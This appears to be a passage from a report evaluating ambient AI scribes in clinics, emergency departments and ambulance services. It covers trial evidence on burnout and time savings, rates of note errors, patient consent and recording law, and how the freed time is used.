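The Wisconsin clinicians' burnout score fell by 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, gives a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.62, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14, but this did not meet the trial's stricter threshold for statistical significance.

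Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and all had been willing to try one. This could bias the burnout results, which relied on clinicians' own reports. The UCLA physicians with DAX reported about as much relief as those with Nabla, although the logs showed that DAX saved hardly any time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from scratch, even if it takes as long, or physicians may feel better because they received a tool they wanted. Tracking sick leave and resignations over a year or two would help to separate these explanations.

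The review of workload studies rates the certainty of the time savings as low. Its pooled estimate is a small reduction in time, but the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase. For burnout, the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no effect. Most of the research covers Abridge and DAX, so buyers of other products have less evidence to use.

### Logged time and remembered time

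Clinicians tend to report saving much more time than computer logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, logs from a single medical group showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The logs covered only the 45 most frequent users out of 79, so the two groups differed. But frequent users should have saved more than the rest, which makes the gap harder to explain. The survey found no significant change in burnout.

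The most striking burnout figures come from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a survey in which the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent within 30 days. According to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*, they also reported 0.9 hours less documentation after hours. The survey had no control group, so it cannot show how much of these changes came from the scribe and how much from enthusiasm, the season or a lighter month.

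Logs from a much larger group of clinicians show no such drop in after-hours work. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. Relative to clinicians without a scribe, their documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, and their total time in the record system fell by 13. Time in the system outside scheduled hours fell by three minutes, which was not significant.

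Raw average documentation time fell by about seven minutes for clinicians who received a scribe and rose by about seven minutes for the others. About half of the apparent benefit may therefore come from preventing an increase, which staff wouldn't experience as extra time. The comparison was not randomised, and most clinicians with a scribe had asked for one.

Only 32 per cent of these clinicians used it in at least half of their visits. These frequent users saved 27 minutes, but requiring everyone to use it might not save as much, because the software may suit the frequent users' patients, accents or writing styles better.

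### Emergency departments, ambulances and dispatch centres

Emergency work has more interruptions and background noise than an outpatient clinic, and far fewer studies have tested AI documentation there. BestBETs' *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* found 73 studies in a search of the literature up to June 2026, but only four addressed whether AI helps emergency doctors with their notes.

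In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When doctors used DAX, an AI scribe, they spent 73 seconds less per visit on notes during the shift and nine seconds more after it. The researchers calculate that a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save 24 minutes. Doctors used it for 18.2 per cent of visits, and at that rate the average saving would be a little over four minutes per shift.

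The doctors chose when to switch the scribe on, and they tended to use it for easier cases. Only 3.7 per cent of the patients seen with the scribe had come by ambulance, compared with 8.1 per cent of those seen without it, and none were in the most urgent category. The researchers adjusted for urgency, age and number of diagnoses. They also checked tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as ordering tests, and found little difference, which suggests that easier cases don't explain the whole saving. But the study excluded the resuscitation area, so it can't show how a scribe would perform when an ambulance crew is treating someone in cardiac arrest.

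Human scribes still save emergency doctors more time than AI scribes do. MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits at four sites. Human scribes reduced the median time per note by 3.3 minutes and AI scribes by 1.6 minutes. A smaller study by Morey and colleagues, summarised in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, found that doctors spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when they used an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they used a human one. However, human scribes cost more, and ambulances seldom have room for them.

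The evidence on dispatchers' workload is even thinner, and much of it comes from suppliers or from managers describing a system they have bought. The Copenhagen trial measured recognition and CPR instructions, but not staff workload. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from a US government agency, contains statements from directors of 911 centres. A director in New Orleans credits AI triage, translation and transcription with reducing the need for overtime, but gives no figures.

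The director in Monterey County, California, reports that an automated system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, which she describes as a 30.31 per cent improvement in efficiency. That is the share of calls resolved, which equals the share of work saved only if every call takes the same time. If the resolved calls would have taken one minute each and the others three, the system saved about 13 per cent of the call-takers' time. Her other estimate, a gain of 7 to 10 per cent, may be more accurate. The system also deals with callers by itself, so these figures can't be used to predict what a support layer would save.

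A dispatch centre could measure workload directly from its telephone and staffing records. Useful figures would include how long dispatchers spend on each call and on the notes afterwards, how long callers wait for an answer, and how often staff miss breaks. The centre would have to collect these figures for several months before introducing the software, and preferably then switch it on only for randomly chosen shifts.

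### Errors in the draft

The trials report little about errors. Physicians in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event, but these findings cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

In Wisconsin, 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently as scored by a language model. Xi explains that the transcripts served as the reference. This method can detect a note that departs from the transcript, but not one that repeats a speech recogniser's mistake. If the clinician said "ninety" and the transcript has "190", a note with "190" counts as accurate.

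In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians counted errors in AI-written notes sentence by sentence. About 1.5 per cent of the sentences contained something invented, and the notes omitted about 3.5 per cent of the content they were checked against. If the sentences with invented content were scattered at random, a little more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The researchers work for a company that makes an AI scribe. They tested many versions of the software, and some did much better than the average.

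It is less clear how many errors remain after the clinician checks the note. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at a Melbourne hospital, is well suited to measuring this because the researchers collected the transcript, the AI's draft and the corrected note for each patient. They could therefore separate the errors that doctors removed from the ones they left in. In a related experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and primary care doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without changing anything. This is concerning because, although messages are not clinical notes, checking fluent text under time pressure is much the same task in both cases.

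A wrong vital sign in a draft record could mislead hospital staff. If a paramedic says "ninety over sixty" and the draft gives 190 over 60, the record suggests high blood pressure when the true reading may be a sign of internal bleeding. A doctor who relied on the record might leave the patient waiting, or might mistake a later reading of 85 for a sudden collapse. The crew's spoken handover and a fresh measurement at the hospital would usually expose the error. But once the paramedic has left, the number in the record may be the only evidence of the patient's condition half an hour earlier. Crews can add corrections to a completed record in ESO but normally can't delete anything.

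Attributing information to the wrong person can be just as dangerous. If a stroke patient's medication list includes their daughter's warfarin by mistake, doctors may withhold a clot-dissolving drug for fear of bleeding. Omissions are often safer, because an empty allergy field prompts the next nurse to ask. An entry of "no known allergies" removes that prompt even if nobody has asked the patient.

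The small emergency study by Morey and colleagues also found that the AI scribe produced lower-quality notes for children than a human scribe did, possibly because a parent describes the symptoms while the child, a nurse and perhaps a sibling also talk. Ambulance crews work in similar conditions, with relatives and police officers in the room, so a pilot should count errors separately for calls with several speakers.

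### Notice, consent and disputes over recording

Seattle's suggested notice tells patients that the crew will use transcription technology and that none of their information will be stored or accessed "outside of where your official medical record exists". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the privacy assessment. The official record is in ESO, but according to the assessment, Corti stores and processes the data in its own cloud until they are deleted. The crew could instead say that a company will process the conversation and delete it after a stated period, but the assessment doesn't give that period.

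It is also inconsistent about whether the transcript is kept. According to one passage, the department keeps nothing after the transfer to ESO, but according to the next, it stores the original transcript and the handwritten notes under city rules. Early deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also destroys the evidence an investigator would need to determine whether a wrong blood pressure came from the recogniser, the language model or the crew.

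The department's approach to unconscious patients is debatable. The assessment relies on implied consent, the principle that someone who can't speak would probably want help. This principle supports treating the patient more strongly than it supports transcribing the conversation, because the crew can provide the same treatment with handwritten notes. The department could argue that transcription is part of good care if it first showed that the app makes records more accurate.

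The suggested notice is for the patient, but the phone also picks up relatives, neighbours and other responders. In the clinics described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians had to get consent from everyone present before recording. Washington State law normally requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, but one person's consent is enough for conversations of an emergency nature. It is uncertain whether that exception covers a long examination of somebody who turns out to have a minor complaint.

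Few patients refuse when clinicians ask. In Wisconsin, 22 patients declined, less than 0.1 per cent. But the Wisconsin patients were visiting a clinic and could refuse without fearing a delay in treatment. Someone with chest pain may agree to whatever an emergency crew asks. Seattle's crews will note each refusal, so the department could check whether refusals differ by language or neighbourhood.

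In November 2025, a patient of Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, filed a proposed class action over its use of Abridge's scribe. He alleged that the group had recorded his visit without his consent and that his medical record contained a statement that he had agreed. Whatever the outcome, the case shows the danger of ready-made consent statements. Stanford's emergency notes also have a standard section stating that the doctor informed the patient and reviewed the draft. If the software inserts that text automatically, it is poor evidence that the doctor did either.

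### Where the freed time goes

Suppliers and hospitals often promise that clinicians will spend the saved time with patients. Interviews in Wisconsin offer some support for this, as patients said their clinicians seemed more attentive and explained things more clearly. But the researchers interviewed 20 of the 856 patients they invited, and those 20 may have been unusually interested in the subject. Looking at the patient instead of the keyboard can also improve a visit without making it longer.

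Employers could instead fill the time with more appointments. Rotenstein and colleagues found an increase of about half a visit a week, although none of the five centres required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients. Suppose a clinician has 24 hours of appointments a week and therefore saves 48 minutes of documentation. Half of a 30-minute visit would take 15 of those minutes. About eight more would go to other work in the record system, such as answering messages or reading test results, because total time in the system fell by less than documentation time. That leaves about 25 minutes, and the study can't show whether clinicians spent them on patients, colleagues or family.

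In the emergency departments covered by the MGRI Blog's summary, neither human nor AI scribes increased the number of patients doctors treated per hour. Doctors there may have been waiting for beds and test results, in which case saving two minutes on a note would not have sped up the department. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended the software to 556 clinicians, and the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann report that this reduced costs by $4.4 million.

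Ambulance crews and dispatchers have less control over how they use saved time than clinic doctors do, because the next call may already be waiting. If a crew finishes its paperwork ten minutes sooner, the service can send it to someone who would otherwise have waited. That benefits patients and is arguably the best reason to buy an AI scribe. But the crew then treats more patients per shift and may end it more tired. A service that buys one to reduce burnout therefore has to reserve some of the saved time for rest and check that staff got it.
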